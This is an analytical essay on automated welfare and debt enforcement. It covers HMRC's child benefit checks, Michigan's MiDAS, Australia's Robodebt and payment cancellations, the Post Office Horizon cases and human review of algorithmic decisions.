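HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had assumed for the year. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims behind the estimate. At 2026 rates, that is more than two and a half years of child benefit for a family with two children, so the total depends on how long HMRC thinks these claims had run or would have run. It also doesn't deduct what HMRC spent on putting things right, which HMRC has yet to work out. Marks now expects the five-year savings to fall short of the original figure of about £350 million.

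HMRC began a second rollout in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. A separate team checked the handling of every case during the first few months. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, and that proportion should rise if eligible people again reply soonest.

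The most important change for families is that HMRC now asks for evidence and waits a month before suspending payments. About half of the people in the closed cases were still eligible, but those who answered in time only had to do some paperwork and did not lose income. An error rate that is tolerable when an agency is asking for evidence can be indefensible when it is suspending payments.

The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new approaches to fraud and error and "should not be deterred by this experience", provided that it managed the risks through its new oversight arrangements. The results support that view, because HMRC did use travel records to find thousands of people it had been paying wrongly.

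### What counts as an error

The 93% figure for MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, is the share of fraud findings that the state agency judged wrong when it reviewed 22,427 cases in which the software had found fraud with no staff involvement. That is roughly 21,000 wrong findings, about half the number of people Michigan is now thought to have wrongly accused, which is around 40,000. The larger total also includes cases outside that review, some of which staff had handled.

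A success rate on appeal would cover only the people who learned of the accusation, understood it and contested it in time. They may have had stronger cases than average, and a low number of appeals can mean that the notices never reached people. The 22,427 cases are better evidence because the agency examined them whether or not anyone had complained, and it had an incentive to find fewer errors.

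Still, the 93% figure does not show how well the software told honest people from dishonest ones. Software that caught 90% of fraud and wrongly flagged 2% of honest claimants, as in the earlier example, would be wrong in 93% of its accusations if one claimant in 600 were committing fraud. The figure also does not mean that 93% of the accused owed nothing, because someone who made an honest mistake might still have had to repay a smaller sum.

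A debt system can correctly identify someone who was overpaid and still get the amount wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed almost A$3,000 from Deanna Amato, whom the department had overpaid by A$1.48 in one fortnight. A test that checked only whether the software had found an overpaid person would have counted her debt as a success. A test of a debt system therefore has to compare amounts too, and it needs a rule for how large a difference counts as a mistake.

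Comparing amounts would also miss part of what was wrong with Robodebt. A debt based only on averaged income was invalid even if the recipient had hidden income, so judged by legal basis, the error rate for such debts is 100%. The published totals of 433,000 and 526,000 people count people with these invalid debts, so they don't show how many owed nothing. It is probably impossible to establish now how many had been overpaid, because the department never collected the records that would show it.

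Even when an agency's method is lawful, the agency needs to know how often it will get the facts wrong. An accuracy figure is of no use if the method has no legal basis.

### A test before launch

A useful test starts with a random sample of everyone the system will cover, as HMRC's did. Unlike HMRC's, it should leave everyone's payments unchanged while the software flags people and investigators establish the facts of each case.

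Estimating how often the system wrongly flags people takes fewer cases than people tend to expect. If investigators examine n flagged cases and find a share p of them wrong, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 cases, about half of them wrong, the margin is about five percentage points either way. Estimating how many overpaid people the software misses takes far more work, because they are rare among those it does not flag. In the worked example, a random check of 3,000 unflagged people would find about three who were overpaid.

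The pilot probably included enough cases from Northern Ireland to reveal the problem there, although HMRC's Jonathan Athow told the Treasury Committee that there had probably been only about 140, perhaps too few. In the rollout, according to Marks, 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry were eligible, or 90%. Overall, 39% of the pilot's cases were wrong. With 140 cases, the margin of error around that figure would have been eight points, so a regional figure close to 90% would have been unmistakable. The payroll check may have hidden part of the problem, but it seems more likely that nobody broke the results down by region.

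The investigators also need evidence that doesn't depend on the software's assumptions. They need payslips or bank records to check averaged income, and might use a school register or a phone call to check residence. If someone doesn't answer, the test should count the case as unresolved until an investigator finds out more. HMRC's pilot began with telephone interviews but dropped them because few people attended.

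The pilot's result applies only to the process used in the pilot. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board overseeing the data sharing about the changes it planned after the pilot, and did not think it had to. In a written answer in January 2026, a Treasury minister still described the pilot as the best assessment of the method's effectiveness (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*), although the rollout had by then produced far more evidence about what HMRC was doing.

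Finally, the agency should decide in advance what result would make it stop. One way is to judge how many times worse it is to take money from an eligible person than to miss an ineligible one. If it is k times worse, suspending payments makes sense only while the share of suspensions that are wrong is below 1/(1 + k). At k = 3 the limit is 25%. The pilot's 39% would be acceptable only if a wrongful suspension were less than about 1.6 times as bad as missing an ineligible person. HMRC does not seem to have made this comparison. The auditor has since recommended that HMRC spell out how much risk it will accept.

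The limit should still apply after launch. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, before the rollout sped up in mid-September. It could have tracked only that group and divided the number of people it had confirmed as eligible by all 2,000, including those still waiting for a decision. Barring corrections, that fraction can only rise as cases close, so the agency can stop once the fraction passes the limit, without waiting for the remaining cases.

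## Notifying people and deciding who must prove what

A debt that an agency has calculated is still only an allegation. Whether it holds up depends largely on which side has the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce evidence or lose. In an ordinary debt case, the burden falls on whoever is asking for the money. A plumber who sues over an unpaid bill has to show that the customer ordered the work and agreed to pay for it. But a customer who claims to have paid already usually has to prove it.

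A benefits agency that wants money back is claiming that it overpaid, so it should have to prove the overpayment. Michigan and Australia instead left people to disprove it, by sending them questions and counting a missing answer against them.

The ordinary rule has exceptions. Australian tax law makes a taxpayer who contests an assessment in court prove that it is wrong, partly because the taxpayer holds the records. Courts also rule against defendants who never respond, though the collector generally has to show that someone delivered the court papers. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research charity, found in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits ended in such rulings in the places that kept figures. Pew treated this as a sign that the courts were failing.

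### How much silence proves

An agency could argue that an innocent person would have answered. That is sometimes true, but it depends on whether the notice arrived.

Suppose software flags 1,000 people, 400 of whom owe nothing. Among people who see the notice, 90% of those who owe nothing reply, and 50% of those who owe money reply. The agency bills everyone who doesn't reply.

| Share of notices that people see | Silent, owe nothing | Silent, owe money | Wrong share among the silent |
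|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 300 | 12% |
| 60% | 184 | 420 | 30% |
| 10% | 364 | 570 | 39% |

Before anyone replied, 40% of the group owed nothing. If only a tenth of the notices get through, that share is almost as high among the people who don't reply, so the agency learns almost nothing from their silence. Even with perfect delivery, about one in eight of the people who don't reply owes nothing. The 90% reply rate is also optimistic, since it assumes that nearly everyone understands the letter and can find the papers to answer it.

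### Questions in a dormant account

When records conflicted, Michigan's MiDAS software sent the claimant a questionnaire. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that the questionnaire was meant to resolve the conflict and any "potential intentional misrepresentation". MiDAS sent it to the online account the person had used to claim benefits. The software also reviewed old claims, and someone who had since found a job had little reason to log in again. A class action filed in state court in 2015 alleged that claimants could not answer the questions because they never saw them, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

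Claimants who sued in federal court said they had ten days to respond, and that the software found them guilty of fraud if they did not. Failing to answer an unread message is not evidence of what someone intended years earlier. The claimants said they then had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know there was anything to appeal.

Replying to the agency did not always help. In spring and early summer 2014, claimants showed administrative law judges records that disproved the accusations. They had already sent those records to the agency, which had not considered them, according to Government Technology. That July, one judge dismissed a fraud allegation and blamed MiDAS for the notice.

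The state auditor reported in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), from the trade publication Open Minds, summarised the audit as finding that the accused missed their appeal deadlines because the agency had failed to give them proper notice in 2014.

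In January 2017 federal judge Robert Cleland ordered Michigan to stop collecting on fraud findings from the MiDAS period unless its staff had reviewed the case individually and sent the claimant a new notice. The state had agreed to the order, so the order was not a contested ruling that the old notices were unlawful.

The *Cahoo* lawsuit included a due-process claim against agency officials. The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond first. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what it would cost the government. In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the claim go ahead. It held that the claimants' allegations, if true, described a violation of rights so well established that the officials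 could not claim immunity.

### A request to confirm

In its first Robodebt letters, the department asked people to go online and confirm or update their past income, generally within 21 days, but did not accuse them of anything. A reader could easily take this for routine record-keeping, and people no longer on benefits might reasonably have thought it did not concern them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters left out the number of the helpline the department had set up for the scheme.

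People who did understand the request often could not meet it. The department asked for payslips or bank statements for work done as long as seven years earlier, although Centrelink had advised people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some of the employers had closed.

If someone did not reply, the department applied the averaging calculation by default and usually added a 10% penalty. Deanna Amato had moved house and learned of her debt only when the department took her tax refund.

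The number of people who never replied is hard to determine, because the 99,404 people the department had billed using averaged income by late January 2017 include some who had logged on and confirmed their yearly totals.

Carney, the former tribunal member, argued in 2018 that the scheme had unlawfully shifted the burden of proof onto recipients. The best reply is that recipients knew where they had worked and had a legal duty to report their income correctly, which would be a good reason to ask them first. It does not explain why the department no longer asked employers as well, when Amato's employer supplied her records so quickly.

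### Who can afford to answer

Researchers call the effort and strain of dealing with a government procedure *administrative burden*. *Administrative Burden* (2018), by Moynihan and Pamela Herd, another public policy scholar, divides it into finding out what the rules require, complying with them, and psychological strain such as stress or shame. A Robodebt recipient had to work out what a letter about "confirming" income meant, spend evenings chasing old employers, and live with being suspected of cheating.

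Some economists have defended hassle as a filter, on the theory that people in real need will put up with it. Deshpande and Li tested this in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), using closures of US Social Security offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education, which suggests that hassle is a poor filter.

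From June 2018, Arkansas required some adults to report work or similar activity to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), a survey by Sommers and colleagues of the people affected, found that more than 95% of those the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about it. Most people who lost coverage had probably failed only to report, so their silence was poor evidence that they were ineligible.

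These are studies of people keeping or claiming benefits, not disputing debts, but the mechanism should carry over. If anyone who can produce old payslips can clear a false debt, the false debts that remain will fall disproportionately on people who are ill, move often or read English poorly. In the agency's records, people who failed to rebut a false claim will then look much like people who owed the money.

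### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Auditors, investigators, lawyers and judges, rather than software, decided the cases against Britain's sub-postmasters, the self-employed managers who run most of the country's post offices. The Post Office scandal therefore helps show the effect of the burden of proof separately from the effect of removing human review.

In 1999 the Post Office began moving its branches to Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually held, the Post Office expected the manager to cover the shortfall. Horizon gave managers no way to register a dispute. They had to accept the balance before starting the next accounting period, and they could not see the technical records that might have revealed a fault.

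Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his accounts. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself. In 2007 the High Court held that Castleton had signed the accounts and so had to prove that they were wrong. It ordered him to pay about £25,000, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. The judge reached the wrong decision after a full trial because the rule required Castleton to find a bug in a system he could not inspect.

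In 2019, the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters that Horizon's defects could create false shortfalls and had done so. It also held that the older standard contract made sub-postmasters liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants, so the Post Office had been demanding more than the contract allowed.

In criminal cases in England and Wales, a 1984 law required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its output. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, leaving a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. As SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts, the convictions of hundreds of sub-postmasters exposed how weak that presumption was. Defendants can rebut it, as the barrister Mason (2025) notes in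 *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, but sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it.

The Ministry of Justice invited proposals for reform until 15 April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 it still listed this as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that it had not yet announced a decision. Going back to the old rule might not be enough. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the 1984 provision and the presumption that replaced it were out of date. The call covers only criminal cases, so it would not directly help someone like Castleton, whom the Post Office sued for a debt.

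### The tax office letters of 2026

The burden of proof is in dispute again in Australia, this time between the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) and employers. Employers must pay a share of each worker's earnings into a pension fund, a system known as superannuation or "super". Those who pay too little or too late owe the ATO a charge that includes interest.

In September 2026, accountants complained about letters from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) warning employers that they "may not have met" their quarterly obligations. The ATO listed the quarters and told the employer to lodge a statement for each one, according to Accountants Daily's *‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in* (2026). A restructuring expert had seen more than 30 examples. Tse (2026) wrote in *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* that the ATO threatened owners with a possible audit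 unless they paid or proved the data wrong.

The ATO compares what employers report through their payroll software with what pension funds report receiving. Its guidance for pay from July 2026, *How we check Payday Super compliance* (2026), lists several reasons why the two might differ even when the money has arrived. An employer may have paid under a different business number, the ATO may be unable to identify a worker, or a report may have been late or incomplete. The disputed letters concerned earlier quarters under older rules, but the same mismatches could presumably have occurred then.

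Some of the complaints are weaker than they sound. Accountants Daily's *The ATO ‘doesn’t want to budge’* (2026) reported that the owner of several Melbourne restaurants was shocked to receive a demand and said the contributions had been paid, only "a little bit late". Late payment triggers the charge, so the ATO was probably right. *Objection to requirement to lodge super guarantee statements* (Juliesa6, 2025), a tax professional's post on the ATO's forum, describes a more troubling case. The post says that the employer had paid early every quarter, and that neither the writer nor the client's tax agent could find out which employees or quarters the ATO meant. The letter demanded that the employer lodge the statements or face an audit.

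The ATO has said in its defence that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes. Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior official, told a Senate committee in October that the ATO had used "what would be described as AI for decades" but kept it separate from data matching, according to Accountants Daily's *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (2026). But the complaint is about whether the data are right and who has to prove it, and those problems can arise without AI, as they did in Robodebt.

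The ATO has better arguments. Unpaid super left workers an estimated A$7.25 billion short in 2023–24. Employers also keep payroll records and often have accountants, so answering is much easier for them than it was for a former student on Austudy. The ATO says it has sent letters like these for several years, and one of its deputy commissioners had promised not to act on every data mismatch under the new rules, as Brownlee (2026) reported in *ATO clarifies compliance approach for incoming Payday Super regime*. Employers who didn't reply were threatened with an audit, in which someone would presumably look at the records, rather than an automatic debt. In that respect the letters are more like the enquiries Australian compliance officers made before Robodebt than like Robodebt itself.

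People outside the ATO cannot easily tell how often the letters were wrong. According to the ATO's *Super guarantee annual employer compliance results* (2026), it sent 97,830 "prompts" in 2025–26, a category that appears to include these letters, and they raised A$467.3 million in charges. That is an average of about A$4,800 each, compared with roughly A$58,000 for each completed audit or review. The results do not show how many prompted employers owed nothing. If, to avoid an audit, an employer paid a charge it did not owe, it would appear in the total as a success. Employers have a considerable incentive to pay without disputing the charge, since the maximum penalty for failing to supply a statement during an audit, or for lodging it late, is 200% of the charge.

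The ATO had also received a warning about its letters in general. In July 2025 the Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO* (2025) found that only 41% of them had any measure of effectiveness and that the ATO could take several years to act on feedback. According to Tse's *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (2026), the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said on 17 November 2026 that the ATO had paused the super letters while it improved its processes.

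### Asking for money without reversing the burden

The cheapest improvement would be to send the evidence with the claim, since an agency that has calculated a debt already holds the figures. If the department had told the student described earlier that it was assuming A$600 of income in every fortnight of the year, the student would have seen the mistake at once. An employer needs the worker's name, the quarter, the amount due and the date the fund reported receiving the money. In Michigan, Martin waited a year and a half for equivalent details. Specific evidence also makes it easier to tell a genuine letter from a scam. One British parent thought HMRC's letter was a scam.

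People also need to reach someone who can see the file and stop the case while they look for documents. Castleton's 91 calls show that a helpline is not enough if its staff can do neither. Michigan's unemployment agency was slow to improve even at answering the phone. *Hello?* (Michigan Building Trades, 2020) reported that in February 2020 state auditors were still finding fault with how the agency handled its calls.

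The hardest rule for an agency to accept would be that silence never counts as proof. If ignoring letters made a debt go away, people who owed money would learn to ignore them. But an agency that gets no reply can try another address or a phone call, and then ask the employer or the bank for records. If the records show an overpayment, the agency has proved the debt and can collect it without the person's cooperation. American law already requires something similar before a state sells a house for unpaid tax. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the Supreme Court held that when the state's letter comes back unclaimed, the state must take further reasonable steps to reach the owner if any are practicable.

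This would cost the agency more, and it could not do this for 20,000 people a week. Robodebt looked cheap partly because hundreds of thousands of recipients took over work from the department's officers, without pay and often without the documents they needed.

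## Putting a person in the decision

Several of these systems already had people in the process, and that didn't always protect anyone. Putting a person back in was the obvious remedy after Robodebt, but how well review works depends on the question the reviewer has to answer and the information and time available to answer it.

### The question nobody asked

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a jobseeker normally loses the payment altogether on the eighth missed task. By then, people have made about ten judgements about the case. Staff at an employment firm have decided five times that the jobseeker had no valid reason for missing a task, and have held an interview to check whether the tasks are manageable. An officer at Services Australia, the benefits agency, has reassessed whether the tasks are manageable. Officers have then investigated three more missed tasks, deciding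 each time whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse.

Before April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if they found no excuse for the last failure. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancelling was the right response, even if the excuse was poor. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

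In practice they never reached that question. When an officer recorded a failure without an excuse, the software cancelled the payment at once, as it had since 2018. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the framework, counts 985 of them on its page *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. They affected the 964 people mentioned earlier.

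DEWR changed nothing because it had intended the new wording to match its existing practice. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy team knew that the new wording would not support automation. Services Australia queried the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet, but the Ombudsman found no record of it raising further concerns after the meeting. The agencies checked whether individual decisions were sound but assumed that the software followed the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, but cancellations continued for almost ten more months.

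Deloitte, the consultancy DEWR hired to examine the system, found no evidence that the software had ever allowed for an officer's discretion. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte wrote that assurance "cannot be provided" about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. It did not assess whether individual decisions were legally valid, so the finding of unlawfulness comes from the Ombudsman.

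Deloitte's own work also needed better checking. It drafted its main report partly with a generative AI model, and the first version cited works that do not exist. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR in October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It maintains that the corrections did not change its findings.

### What officers caught by talking to people

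The framework also produced some of the best evidence of what a human check can catch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) reports on 18,170 alleged failures by people already in the penalty zone, which Services Australia investigated between April 2022 and July 2024. After speaking to the jobseeker, officers rejected 27% of the allegations, or about 4,900.

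In 21% of the rejected cases, the reason was a medical condition that had prevented the person from complying. In another 21%, the person had misunderstood the requirement and, for instance, turned up on the wrong day. In 7%, there had been no failure to comply.

Officers also checked whether jobseekers could manage their tasks. They carried out 3,820 of these assessments between July and September 2024 and found 51% of the people not capable, which erased their demerit points. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. Almost a third of all the assessments therefore depended mainly on information that officers could not have found by rereading the file.

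HMRC's child benefit pilot supports the same conclusion. If all 527 people cleared by the check of payroll records were eligible, that check caught just over a quarter of the mistaken matches. HMRC found the other 1,411 only by contacting the claimants.

Conversations work less well for jobseekers who struggle to speak up for themselves or won't share personal details with a stranger. In the cases the Ombudsman examined, these two factors influenced the result most, and the employment firms' notes often had too little detail to help the people at a disadvantage. This matters because 24% of the people whose payments DEWR unlawfully cancelled had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of those using the employment firms.

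Those 964 people had all failed to satisfy an officer that they had an excuse. DEWR later reviewed their cancellations and, by December 2025, had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of them, about two thirds. Its stated test was whether the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records. But DEWR also told its reviewers to consider information that had emerged since, so two thirds probably overstates the share of cancellations that the original officers could have known were wrong. Even so, the result suggests that many of the checks officers did carry out were poor.

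Review also comes too late in the penalty zone, where the payment stops as soon as the employment firm reports a failure, before anyone at Services Australia investigates. An officer who later accepts the excuse can restore the money, but the jobseeker may already have missed rent. Jobseekers in the other zones get five business days to respond first, and the Ombudsman recommended giving everyone that time.

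Measuring how well officers use discretion is also difficult. DEWR's instructions to its reviewers describe discretion as an area in which different people may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same information. An agency can check afterwards whether somebody was in hospital on the day of an appointment, but it has no correct answer to check against when the question is whether homelessness should have saved a particular person's payment. Auditors can check whether the officer knew about the homelessness and considered it, and can compare how officers treat similar cases.

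### The cancellations that came back

In December 2025 the Australian government promised that human decision-makers would consider a jobseeker's circumstances, including family violence and the risk of homelessness, before reducing or cancelling a payment for missed tasks (DEWR, *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). The Point (2026), an Australian news site, reported that the funding was A$44 million, mostly for these decision-makers, with some for compensation.

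The first cancellations to resume were of a different kind. If a jobseeker's payment is already suspended and they do not get back in touch within four weeks, or do not make up the task they missed, DEWR can cancel it. DEWR paused these cancellations in September 2024 after finding that its software used the wrong dates. In August 2026, its secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that it planned to resume them. Decisions restarted on 26 October, as did suspensions for refusing work.

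DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* gives corrected dates and clearer notices as the basis for the restart, and mentions no officer who considers each case. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that these cancellations happen without human oversight.

This group of cancellations is far larger than the 985 unlawful ones, which occurred over 27 months, or about 440 a year. According to The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the four-week rule in a single year before the pause. Press figures for unlawful cancellations range from 964 to about 310,000 because they count different groups. The higher number is an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of welfare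 lawyers, of everyone whose payments DEWR wrongly cancelled between 2020 and 2024, while the Ombudsman's figure covers only persistent failures.

DEWR has a reasonable case for automating the four-week rule. Many people who stop responding have probably found work and no longer need the payment, and a call from an officer would not change that. But others will be in hospital or have lost their phone, and the software can't distinguish the two groups. DEWR could have officers try to reach only the people with no sign of new earnings, which would take far fewer staff than reviewing every case.

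The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful are still on hold. DEWR expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre objects that extra staff at Services Australia won't help the hundreds of thousands of jobseekers whose payments the employment firms suspend each year. He has a point about scale, since suspensions affect far more people than the cancellations the new staff will handle.

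### A score without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The model compared each application with past ones that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and staff then checked the highest-scoring files by hand.

One input to the tax office's model was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had used this input from March 2016 to October 2018, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. This was separate from the extra scrutiny of 11,000 people with dual nationality.

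According to Amnesty International's report on the model, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who received a flagged file was not told what had raised the score. An official who knew that nationality had contributed could have objected, or at least discounted the score. Without that knowledge, the official could only search the file for a fault.

Childcare paperwork often contains errors. Under the all-or-nothing reading of the law, an official who found €200 of missing receipts could confirm the suspicion and reclaim the whole year's benefit. The official checked whether the paperwork was complete, but not why the tax office had chosen that family. Two families with equally untidy records could therefore fare very differently because the software had sent only one of their files to an official.

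A learned model can also reinforce its own mistakes. If staff mostly examine files that the model flags, they will mostly find errors there, and training on those results will make the flagged groups look riskier than they are. An agency can guard against this by having staff also check some randomly chosen files and record what they find, without telling them which files the model picked.

### Michigan with and without staff

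Michigan reviewed fraud findings that its MiDAS unemployment system had made alone and findings in which staff had played some part, which seems to allow a direct comparison. The figures usually compared are that 93% of the findings made without staff were wrong, against 44% of those made with them, but the 93% comes only from the first batch of cases the state reviewed. Charette's 2018 article reports the fuller results.

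| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Wrong share | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

So the better comparison is between 85% and 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't prove that staff halved the share that were wrong.

Suppose they had not, and that 850 of every 1,000 accusations were false before staff saw them. For the share of false accusations to fall to 44% without staff dropping any real fraud, only about 118 false accusations could remain. Staff would have had to spot 732 of the 850, or 86%. That is possible, but they would have had to be much better at spotting false accusations than the officers and investigators in Australia and Britain appear to have been. It is more likely that staff tended to receive the cases with stronger evidence.

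A 44% error rate is still dreadful for fraud findings. Agency staff had been involved in about 9,900 false accusations, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a minor step in processing the claim.

### Do people correct algorithms?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee such algorithms. Green argued that the evidence showed people could not do what the policies expected of them. In his view, the policies therefore gave false reassurance and made it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency could blame the official at the end of the process when something went wrong. Green wanted agencies to prove that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

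A common explanation for poor oversight is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, however, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

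The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal, and an agency should not rely on its staff staying as careful as they were in the experiment.

In a larger test of whether people correct a biased system, the European Commission's research centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that ran the study, participants were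 just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove the influence of participants' own prejudices.

In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that participants had "largely ignored" the AI's advice. Both accounts can be true, because people who rarely follow advice may still follow good and bad advice equally often. For oversight, the failure to tell good advice from bad matters more than how rarely people follow it. A reviewer who ignores the software indiscriminately will stop wrong decisions only by chance and will reject right ones just as readily.

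Other participants have followed automated advice much more readily. Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), had 528 people screen job applications with simulated AI advice that favoured one racial group. Without the advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

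Child protection offers a more hopeful result. *Better Together?* (2025) reports on a field experiment with staff who decide which reports about children to investigate. Staff who could see an algorithm's score had smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income in whom they investigated than staff working without it. The researchers also estimated that the disparities would have been larger if the algorithm had decided alone than with staff and algorithm together, though the algorithm never decided alone in the experiment.

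These studies measured discrimination, not whether debts were correct, so they don't show how often reviewers catch false debts. Still, the difference between them fits the Australian figures. Someone who screens reports about children has the caller's account as well as the score. Participants in the hiring experiments mostly had a profile on a screen, so their main choice was whether to defer. Human review seems to work best when the reviewer can get information that the software didn't have, so an agency that gives reviewers only the software's output removes most of the reason for having them.

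### The number of reviewers

Reviewers need time to find out anything new about a case. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 notifications a week, the number of staff needed to review every case depends almost entirely on the minutes allowed per case. The table assumes a 35-hour week with no leave or training.

| Time per case | Reviewers for 20,000 cases a week | What fits in the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 19 | Confirming that the name and the sum are on the screen |
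| 30 minutes | 286 | Reading the file and perhaps making one call |
| 4 hours | 2,286 | Contacting the person and employer, then comparing pay records |

At the old pace of 20,000 cases a year, four-hour reviews would need only about 50 people, allowing for six weeks of leave and other absence. Keeping the old routine as the scheme expanded would have required the department to find more than 2,000 extra officers. This is why removing human review and expanding a scheme tend to go together.

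But the checking work would have been temporary. At four hours each, checking all 866,857 mismatches from the plan's first three tax years would have taken about 2,150 person-years. If an officer costs A$100,000 a year including overheads, that comes to about A$215 million, roughly an eighth of the A$1.7 billion that the government hoped to save over five years. These are rough assumptions, and some cases would have needed more than four hours. Still, they suggest that the government could have afforded to check every case if the debts were real. But the checks would have shown that many of the debts were wrong, which would have reduced the savings.

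More reviewers do not guarantee a low error rate. Suppose the software's wrong share is w, reviewers clear a fraction d of the wrong cases, and they mistakenly clear a fraction m of the right ones. Then:

wrong share after review = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − m)]

In the earlier example, software flagged 28,800 people, of whom 19,800 owed nothing. If reviewers clear 80% of those 19,800 and mistakenly clear 10% of the 9,000 who do owe money, 3,960 wrong cases and 8,100 right ones remain. The share of people on the list who owe nothing falls from 69% to 33%, which is a big improvement but still one person in three. Reducing the software's errors is therefore at least as important as hiring people to catch them.

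An agency can also easily check whether its reviewers are just approving everything. If reviewers change only 2% of decisions, and a random check shows that 39% were wrong before review, they have caught at most 2 of every 39 errors, or about 5%. The agency could also slip in files whose correct answer it already knows. It should test its reviewers before launch, as Green proposed, because a review that fails the test offers little protection.

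### What the law counts as human involvement

Australian social security law lets the department arrange for a computer, rather than a person, to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. The courts have not settled whether a person must make every discretionary decision. The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, an agency could try to avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. European privacy regulators rejected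 this approach in 2018 guidance, where they said that the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

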